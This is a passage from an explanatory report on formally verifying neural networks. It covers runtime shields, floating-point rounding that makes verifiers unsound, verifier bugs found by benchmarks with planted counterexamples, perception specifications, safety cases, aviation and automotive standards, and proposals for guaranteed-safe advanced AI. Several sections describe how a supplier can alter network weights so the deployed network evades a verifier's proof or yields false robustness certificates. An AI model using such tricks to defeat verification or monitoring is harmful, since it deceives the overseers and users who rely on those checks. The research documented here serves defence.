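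The specification language Vehicle, which handles the rescaling automatically, can also pass a proved property to the proof assistant Agda for use in a proof about a larger system. For the car, the user would write the induction in Agda and use the network property as one of its premises. The final theorem would therefore depend on the network verifier being correct. Teuber and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Vehicle could import only linear properties. This restriction rules out the exact braking condition but would allow the stricter rule *p* ≤ 3*v*.

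### Runtime shields

Instead of proving properties of the network, engineers can check each of its commands while the system runs. The software can reuse the formula from step 2 of VerSAILLE. It evaluates the formula on the current state and the proposed command, and if the result is false, it blocks the command and substitutes a safe one. For the car, full braking is always a safe substitute, because it keeps every state in *S* inside *S*.

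Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of replacing unsafe actions chosen by their first highway network. A monitor used a fixed fallback, and a shield used the safe action that the network scored highest. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front braked hard, the network crashed in 99.6% on its own and in none with either the monitor or the shield. All runs started inside the invariant, and the protection depends on the same assumptions about brakes, timing and sensors as a proof about the network would.

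*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes two drawbacks of shields. The check takes time at every step, and searching for a safe replacement can be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. The replacement may also be a poor choice for the robot's task, even if it is close to the original action.

To reduce both drawbacks, they combine a shield with verification. A large model reads camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads simple sensor data, such as laser distance measurements, and chooses the robot's action. The verifier looks for sensor readings at which the small network acts safely for every possible list of numbers, so the result does not depend on what the large model outputs. The shield runs only when the sensor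 readings are outside the regions that the verifier has certified.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

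No shielded robot broke a safety rule in these tests. The shield replaced about one in 90 of the off-the-shelf model's actions, which lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points, so even infrequent replacements can reduce success substantially. In 18 trials with a physical indoor robot, the success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield, but the robot collided in 27.8% of the trials without it and in none with it.

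The certificate is weaker than the proofs described so far because the verifier relies on random samples. In the simulated tasks, the target was 99.99% confidence that violations occupy at most 0.5% of the certified volume. The shield does not check actions in that volume, so a robot that often visits a faulty part of it could break the rules often. The rules also restrict single actions in response to sensor readings. Following them is guaranteed to prevent collisions only if someone has shown, as for the braking car, that the robot can still avoid a collision after any permitted action.

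## Whether the proof covers the network that runs

A proof that a braking network always brakes in time usually concerns the theoretical network, the function its weights define in exact real arithmetic. The car runs the deployed network, a program that rounds the result of almost every calculation. Their outputs normally differ only slightly, but a proof has to cover every input, including those where a slight difference changes the answer.

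### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks usually run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits with 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that. A program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore returns 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it returns the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program does the subtraction first.

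The order of addition matters because networks mostly compute long sums, which programs often split among parallel processors. Szász and colleagues note that the order can depend on the hardware, the software library, the amount of memory and the number of inputs the program handles at once. It can also vary between runs, so one input can have several possible outputs.

Rounding can also break a property even when the computation has no long sums. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never decreases as *x* grows. In single precision, SoftSign returns 0.9375 for the input 15 but about 0.93749994 for the larger input 15.00000286. A correct proof of monotonicity in real arithmetic therefore does not cover the single-precision program.

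### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is itself a program that rounds. Many developers deal with this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range still contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it declares true holds for the theoretical network, and practically sound if every such property holds for the deployed network. For the requirement that an output is never negative, the verifier has to prove one of these claims:

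- **Theoretical:** *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in the stated set.
- **Practical:** *z* ≥ 0 for every *x* in the stated set that the program can represent, and for every output *z* that the program can produce from *x*.

The possible outputs depend on the number format, the rounding rules and the orders in which the program may add.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound in theory but unsound in practice. Their theorem concerns interval analysis of a plain sum, an operation that every network contains. If the deployed program may add the numbers in any order, then for some numbers and some order of analysis, the computed range misses an output the program can produce.

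The sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ shows how this happens. From left to right, every step is exact in single precision, so interval analysis gives a range containing only 2. But if a program starts with 1 + 2²⁴, the result rounds to 2²⁴. Adding the other 1 gives 2²⁴ again, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the exact answer is also 2. Linear bound propagation has the same weakness, since for fixed inputs it reduces to the same calculation.

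Interval analysis is practically sound if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The proof then applies only to that setup, and a software library update could invalidate it. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the most extreme results. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always produce these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect finding them is NP-hard.

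Researchers tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. Its accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version's accuracy switched between these values on a graphics processor when the program processed ten images at once instead of one.

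All eight verifiers detected the fault in that version but missed it in two others. One of these fails at a different numerical precision from the verifier's. The other fails only under orders of addition that none of the experiment's eight environments used, so this failure is possible but nobody observed it. The results show that a network's supplier can make the deployed network behave differently from what a verifier has proved.

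### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the theoretical network because of a bug in its code. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so the contest had no direct evidence against these answers, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem involving an external solver.

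Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe a way to catch such mistakes by building networks with known counterexamples. For each counterexample, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region around an example. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and to correctly classify the other points that attacks found. They then ran stronger attacks, including one that made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample those attacks found.

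Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Each counterexample shows that a property is false, so a verifier that claims to prove that property has a bug. When set to split activations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each claimed to prove ten of the false properties. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove 29. The tests found no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could read the vision transformers among the networks.

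The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both use to calculate bounds. Some image networks contain average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. The library treated the distance between neighbouring windows as equal to their width, so its bounds were wrong when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and the fix was added to both verifiers. Because the verifiers share this code, agreement between them was not independent evidence. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from how it interacts with a commercial optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown.

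The benchmark detects a bug only if the verifier reports a proof. On most of the 206 problems, the tools reached no answer within 100 seconds, so those runs don't test whether the tools are sound.

VNN-COMP 2026 used a separate version, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, with two networks and 60 problems. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties | Score |
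|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, but a single penalty cost it first place. The contest counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so these penalties do not necessarily mean that a tool "proved" a false property.

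### Which counterexamples count

To check a reported counterexample, the contest organisers run the network on the counterexample's input and ignore the output the tool reported. Rounding complicates even this check. Earlier contests allowed for rounding by accepting inputs slightly outside their limits, which can cause a true property to be judged false.

A network can magnify a small error in its input. For example, *y* = ReLU(1000·(*x* − 1)) is 0 for every input between 0 and 1. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside this range, it accepts *x* = 1.0001, where the output is 0.1.

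A tolerance on the output is easier to control. Allowing an error of 0.0001 there moves the limit on *y* by exactly that amount, whatever the network. The 2026 rules therefore treat inputs and outputs differently:

| Reported counterexample | Result for the tool | Effect on a tool that answered UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Input meets its limits exactly, and output violates the property exactly | 10 points | Its answer is wrong and loses 150 points |
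| Input meets its limits exactly, but output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 points | None |
| Any other | Loses 150 points | None |

The middle row protects tools that find a real counterexample very close to the limit, where the organisers' run may round differently.

The organisers run every network on an ordinary processor with the same version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, so the results are repeatable. But ONNX Runtime also rounds its calculations, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another version could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

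The check catches faulty tools. Agate, a new entry, received 955 penalties and scored zero. Its developer partly attributes this to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

### Proofs that a small program can check

UNSAT answers have no comparable check, so the contest's organisers eventually want proofs of them. A large, fast verifier would search for a proof and write it down, and a much simpler program would then check each step.

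For the earlier network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the written proof would list the cases *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, with a short calculation for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each calculation is correct. For larger ReLU networks, the proof can list multipliers for the linear conditions in each case, chosen so that the multiplied conditions add up to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. Because the checker does not have to search for the cases or the multipliers and can calculate with exact fractions, it can be small enough for someone to prove its code correct.

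The main drawback is the length of the proof, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues add that existing methods for producing proofs work only with a specific verifier.

A checked proof also depends on how the software reads the network file. If the verifier and the checker both misinterpret a pooling layer, the proof can be valid for a different network from the one that runs. If the checker uses real arithmetic, the proof still covers only the theoretical network, which computes without rounding.

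### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can invalidate the results of a formally verified program that certifies the robustness of image classifiers. The program calculates in exact fractions and has been proved correct for the theoretical network, in which nothing is rounded. But it issued false certificates for three ordinary networks running in single precision.

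These false certificates covered only tiny changes to an image, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes normally used with these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through certified test images found no false certificates. Rounding therefore seems unlikely to matter much for these networks in practice, although the search could have missed some false certificates.

The results were worse when Murray assumed that an adversary had chosen the weights. An altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal size, and the search proved at least 24 of these certificates false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

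Murray's remedy builds on the method that Leino and colleagues used to make classifiers abstain. Let *m* be the winning class's lead over a rival, and let *L* limit how much this lead can change per unit of distance in the input. In real arithmetic, the classification is robust within a distance *ε* if *m* > *Lε* for every rival. No such *L* works for the deployed network, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the original *L* and adds two allowances for rounding:

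*m* > *Lε* + *E*₀ + *E*₁

*E*₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the input itself, and *E*₁ bounds it at every input within *ε*. For example, if *m* = 0.5, *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.3, the program may issue a certificate only if *E*₀ + *E*₁ is less than 0.2.

The stricter test certifies fewer inputs. Before deployment, engineers can recover some of them by also running the network in double precision, which allows tighter error bounds. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for single-precision networks:

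| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

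The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the photographs' inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, which makes the allowance for rounding take up more of the lead. The network's size is not the cause, since the network for 62 classes has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Calculating the numbers used to obtain *L* takes another 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray also compared the method with ERAN, an older tool that accounts for rounding, using settings that favoured ERAN. On five image tasks, Murray's method still certified between 77% and 99.9% of the correctly classified images that it could certify in real arithmetic. ERAN's figure was 99.6% on MNIST but between 1% and 70% on the other four.

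In double precision, the method lost no certificates by allowing for rounding. In 16-bit precision, it certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not cover hardware that combines several operations into one. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that issues the certificates.

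### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Source code can specify the number types and the order of operations, which a description of the network as a mathematical function leaves out. General-purpose software verifiers already analyse these details in other programs. In one such program, a number-conversion error led to the loss of a $370 million rocket.

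*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight of these tools on 912 verification problems written in C. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew each correct answer in advance because they had either built it into the program or tried every possible input.

On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also lacked full support for standard mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, and giving them explicit code for these functions hardly helped. The benchmark has been part of the main software verification contest since its 2026 edition, which may encourage developers to improve the tools. For now,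 the tools can check small components but not large image classifiers such as VGG-16.

Engineers can also make verification easier by using fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/65,536. Adding two such numbers is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of addition no longer matters. Multiplication still rounds, but by no more than one step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a possible route to practically sound verification but do not test them. The main drawback is the limited range. With 32 bits and steps of 1/65,536, no number can exceed about 32,768. Engineers have to prove that every intermediate result stays within range, or rescale the network so that it does.

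### What an ONNX file leaves open

All these methods need an exact definition of what the network file means, and ONNX still has no formal semantics. The pooling bug shows the risk, since the verifiers' shared library misinterpreted a standard layer without giving a warning.

A real-number semantics would define only the theoretical network. Programs can compute a convolution by several methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently, and ONNX files do not specify the method or the order of additions. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows queries about 32-bit numbers, but the same ONNX file can still give different outputs on different machines. A semantics for the deployed network would have to either fix these choices or list every permitted one, and a practically sound verifier would then have to cover them all.

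## Whether the specification says what safety requires

A proof that holds for the deployed program can still concern the wrong property. For the braking car, engineers could derive the right property from the equations of motion, because the network received the gap and the speed as numbers. A network that reads camera images receives neither, and nobody has a formula for requirements such as "detect every pedestrian".

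### Why "pedestrian" has no formula over pixels

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a car that brakes automatically when a network recognises an obstacle. The requirement on the whole system is easy to write:

at all times: if the car is moving, then distance(car, obstacle) > Δ

Here Δ is the minimum safe distance. The positions in the formula are already numbers. But Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception.

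The precondition is the hard part to write, because it would have to select every array of pixel values that shows a pedestrian, in any clothing, posture and light, and with any part of the body hidden behind a parked car, and exclude every other array. Anyone who could write this condition could use it as the detector, as with Bollig's example of the dog.

A single image may not determine whether a pedestrian is present. A child at the kerb and a life-size photograph of a child on the side of a bus can produce the same image, so no formula over a single image can be right in both cases.

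Human labels do not fully solve the problem either. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies. One described labelling whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane, which has no clear answer while somebody is changing lanes. Another gave "no more than one collision in a billion hours" as an example of a top-level requirement. Engineers could often estimate how accurate the perception system had to be to meet such a requirement, but found it much harder to derive requirements for the training data and its labels.

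### Small regions around known images

The usual substitute is local robustness, which covers only a small box around each labelled image.

Ideally, the boxes would cover the data manifold, the set of inputs the network will receive in use. For an image network, the manifold is a tiny part of the input space, since almost every random array of pixel values looks like noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the manifold, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour elsewhere. They add that the manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition.

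Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, found that no image in the MNIST test set of handwritten digits lies within 0.2 of a reference image, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Proving that the network classifies correctly throughout every box of this size around a reference image would therefore not guarantee the classification of any test image.

The measure of distance partly explains this result. A box limits the change to each pixel, and two images of a handwritten 1 nearly always have some pixel that is ink in one image and paper in the other. That single pixel makes the distance between them almost 1, however alike they look.

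Larger boxes would cover more images but would also contain more counterexamples. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), one image of a 1 has a neighbour 0.2 away that the network classifies as an 8. A box around that image must therefore extend less than 0.2 from it for the property to hold.

Language classifiers show the same trade-off. *NLP Verification* (2024) tested boxes around the lists of numbers that represent sentences. For an ordinary network, when the boxes extended 0.005 in each direction, a verifier proved 89% of them on one dataset and 98% on another. At 0.05, it proved none on the first dataset and 5% on the second. It proved at most about 4% of boxes large enough to enclose groups of related sentences.

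### Letting a second network define the concept

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a network inside the specification. Suppose *f* turns camera images into driving commands, and engineers train a separate network *g* to recognise stop signs. The property is then

for every image *x*: if *g*(*x*) = "stop sign", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

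An existing verifier can check this by analysing both networks together. Xie and colleagues built a tool for this on top of the verifier Marabou and tested it on traffic signs and handwritten digits.

This also assumes that *g* recognises stop signs correctly. If *g* fails to detect a sign half covered in snow, the precondition excludes that image and the property places no constraint on *f* there. The verifier may also report a false counterexample if *g* mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign and *f* correctly keeps driving. Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to miss the same signs, so Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply reference networks.

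The verifier searches all possible images, including meaningless ones that *g* misclassifies. Another network that recognises realistic images could exclude these, but the proof would then depend on that network too.

### Describing the scene instead of the image

Engineers can also write the specification about the scene in front of the camera. Let *s* list the positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the shape of the road and other relevant facts, and let *R*(*s*) be the image that the scene produces. Seshia and colleagues use this idea to define semantic robustness, which requires similar scenes to give similar outputs. It also gives a formula for the original requirement:

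for every permitted scene *s*: if *s* contains a pedestrian, then *f*(*R*(*s*)) = "pedestrian"

This formula distinguishes between the child and the photograph on the bus, because they are different entries in *s*. But if both produce the same image, a network whose only input is that image cannot label both correctly.

To check the formula, engineers need a program that computes *R*, usually a graphics simulator or a network that generates images. They have to assume that the program produces every image the real camera could. If it never draws raindrops on the lens, the proof does not cover a wet lens. CLIPPER's emergency-braking proof had this limitation. Perception contracts avoid modelling images by bounding the error in the vision system's estimate, but that bound comes from measurements.

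### Using the network's own activation patterns

Geng and colleagues take the specification from inside the trained network. An activation pattern lists some ReLUs that must be active and others that must be inactive. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they ran the network on all the training images of ones and kept each ReLU that was in the same state for at least 99% of them. The property is

for every input *x*: if *x* follows the pattern, then the network classifies *x* as a 1

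The precondition doesn't limit the distance between images, so it can cover images that look quite different. Marabou proved the property. Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern of ReLU states. When the researchers kept only the ReLUs that were in the same state for all the training images, the pattern covered 99% of the images of the digit 1, but the property became false.

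The 2024 study increased coverage by removing ReLUs from the pattern that were unnecessary for the proof. For the digit 0, this shrank the pattern from 751 ReLUs to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%, but it took 751 calls to the verifier. The method could not produce proofs for VGG-19, a large image classifier, because verifiers could not handle the resulting queries.

Even in a small network, patterns can leave many inputs uncovered. The 2024 study also measured what share of the inputs with the advice "weak left" each method covered in an ACAS Xu network during a head-on encounter. Boxes around three chosen points covered 4%, and a pattern learned from the same points covered 11%. The best pattern, learned from the whole region, covered 32%.

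A more basic objection to this method is that the pattern describes the network, so a proof shows that the network is consistent with itself, not that the image shows a 1. In the extreme case, the precondition could be "the network gives 1 the highest score". This would cover every image the network calls a 1, and the property would be true of any network, however bad.

The method therefore needs separate evidence that inputs following the pattern belong to the right class. On the MNIST test set, no image of another digit followed the pattern for 1. But four images with other labels followed the pattern for 2, so a proof for that pattern would guarantee that the network classifies those four as 2, contrary to their labels. Some MNIST labels are doubtful, which is a problem for every specification that relies on examples.

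### Consistency rules for a wildfire detector

A consistency rule specifies how the output may change when something known about the input changes, without defining the concept itself. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) tested two such rules on an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems.

Refaeli and colleagues verified properties of only the second of two networks in an alarm system. The first network searches infrared images for suspicious spots. The second, with 92,481 parameters, receives a patch of 25 by 25 pixels from two consecutive frames and outputs a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*.

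They used 2,011 real background patches without fires and added an artificial fire signal *t* to the later frame. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the two frames, the network's input is

*x*(*α*) = (*b*₁, *b*₂ + *αt*)

where *α* is the strength of the signal. The brightness rule requires that strengthening the fire never lowers the score below its original value:

for every *α* from 1 to 2: *f*(*x*(*α*)) ≥ *f*(*x*(1))

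The blur rule concerns differences between cameras. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the lens spreads its light over about 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern depends on the fire's position within the central pixel and on small manufacturing differences. The rule requires the score to be at least *τ* for every permitted position, amount of blur and brightness.

Both rules vary only a few quantities, even though each input has 1,250 pixel values. For the brightness rule, the researchers added a layer that turns the single number *α* into the two frames. For the blur rule, the camera manufacturer supplied a formula that verifiers could not handle, so they trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and placed it in front of the detector. They used α,β-CROWN to check one query per background for each rule:

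| | Brightness rule | Blur rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Refuted | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The refutations of the blur rule are the most worrying results, because each describes a fire within the required range that the detector would miss, provided the simulated blur is accurate. A refutation of the brightness rule shows that a stronger fire can get a lower score, but that score may still be above *τ*. A proof of the brightness rule does not guarantee an alarm, since the original score may already be too low to trigger one.

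Neither rule limits false alarms, so a detector that always gave the same high score would satisfy both and raise an alarm over every patch. The developers control false alarms by choosing *τ* from recorded flights without fires. The proofs also cover only the 2,011 recorded backgrounds, so they don't guarantee how the detector behaves on unseen images. If the first network fails to mark a spot as suspicious, the second never examines it.

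The blur results also assume that the network imitating the blur is accurate. On a sample of test cases, its error was smaller than the sensor's noise, but nobody has yet proved a limit on that error for all permitted inputs. Refaeli and colleagues plan to do so. They already use counterexamples to find backgrounds that cause trouble and to choose new training data.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

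Even a perfect definition of "pedestrian" or "wildfire" would specify only one component of a system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and procedures. Many accidents, she argues, happen without any component failing, because the designers did not foresee how the components would interact.

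One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as contact with the ground. The software then shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs behaved normally and the software met its requirements, so a proof that it met them would not have saved the spacecraft.

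People and procedures can create the same kind of accident. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated them. But the first crew followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. A closed-loop proof that assumed pilots always obey TCAS would not have covered this case.

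Safety engineers therefore start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out what each part of the system must do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) shows where this process fails for perception. To keep a factory robot from hitting anyone, engineers can require it to stop whenever a laser detects an obstacle within its braking distance. A car needs to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for another vehicle. The laser cannot tell them apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. A camera might tell them apart, but engineers cannot write the requirement in terms of its pixels.

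Ferreira and colleagues survey monitors that try to detect a perception network's mistakes while the system runs and then trigger a safe response. Many look for inputs unlike the training data. This is only a rough guide to danger, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

### Component proofs as evidence in a safety case

As Leveson argues, a proof about a component is not sufficient for safety, but engineers can still include it in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a car, one branch of the argument might claim that the brakes stop it in time, another that the network detects pedestrians early enough, and another that the driver knows when to take over.

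A VerSAILLE proof can support the braking claim more strongly than any test, but other parts of the safety case must justify the proof's premises. Local robustness proofs support the detection claim much less, so the evidence for that claim still comes mainly from testing.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement from such a case. When the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under listed conditions. The requirement leaves "pedestrian" undefined but is precise about where and when it applies.

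The conditions describe what can go wrong with the camera, such as scratches, dirt, ageing and low light. Shahbeigi and colleagues sorted these into five groups and removed impossible combinations, which left 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. If any situation in one group can occur with any in the others, there are about 81 million combinations. The researchers leave the choice of which to test first to future work.

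The ACAS Xu results support both sides of this debate. Proofs about the networks did not rule out near collisions, which is consistent with Leveson's argument. But a formal analysis of the closed loop found near collisions that random simulation had missed.

### What current standards ask for

The international standard most directly about formal proof is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness. BSI, the British standards body, lists the 2023 edition as current. Developers must state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect to hold, and describe the network's domain of use by clearly defined attributes. For face recognition, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face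 visible.

An ISO/IEC standard calls formal methods complementary to other ways of building trust in a neural network. It recommends "proxy specifications" for changes in the environment, such as different lighting, and warns that a local robustness guarantee does not extend to other examples in the dataset. It gives no method for showing that a proxy specification captures what safety requires.

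The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September.

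In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to a system's effect on safety. The paper lists the system's intended function, operating conditions, data, expected performance, human oversight and monitoring in use, among other things. Formal proof is not on the list, though a developer could use a proof to support a claim about performance. Several items concern people and operations rather than the network, which is close to Leveson's view.

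EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning called ED-324 or ARP6983. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Developers must first assess the hazards of the whole function and cannot use the new standard if the result is level A or B. The presentation does not mention formal proof and describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so the draft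 relies on measured error rates. A proof would instead rule out errors on every input in a stated set.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue more quickly than a full standard. Under it, developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then present an assurance argument, or safety case. A proof about a network can be part of the evidence, but developers still have to argue that the proved property matters for the vehicle's safety.

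## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe

Some researchers want developers of the most capable AI systems to provide mathematical guarantees of safety before using those systems. This is harder than providing guarantees for a car or an aircraft, which has equations of motion and for which engineers can say which states count as a crash. An AI system that gives advice, writes software or plans research has no such equations, and its harmful outcomes are much harder to list.

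### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce the guarantee, and each can be weak or strong:

| Component | What it must deliver | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The possible results of each action, including every future effect that matters to the specification | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
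| Safety specification | A formula for which results are acceptable and how much risk is tolerable | Rules in ordinary language that another AI system interprets | A hand-written formula for a broad safety property |
| Verifier | A guarantee that others can check | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

In the formal definition, a policy *π* chooses each action based on everything the AI system has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because nobody can assign a single probability to some events. The specification *ψ* gives each pair of policy and world model a score *ψ*(*π*, *m*) between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

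For example, suppose engineers have proved that a car never hits an obstacle while its brakes work. In the world model, the chance of brake failure is between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour. The score is the lowest probability of driving 1,000 hours without a collision, counting every brake failure as a collision. At the highest failure rate, that probability is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99005, so the car just meets a requirement of 99%.

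This is a safety claim about a system rather than a property of a network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, whereas safety usually depends on outcomes. They use "safety" to mean the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour, which is broader than Lamport's use of the term.

Their definition also allows risk estimates that approach the true value as the computation runs longer. Such an estimate may still be too low when the developer stops the computation. They therefore count a guarantee as strong only if the developer at least knows how much of the state space remains unchecked.

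### Replacing the network with a provable program

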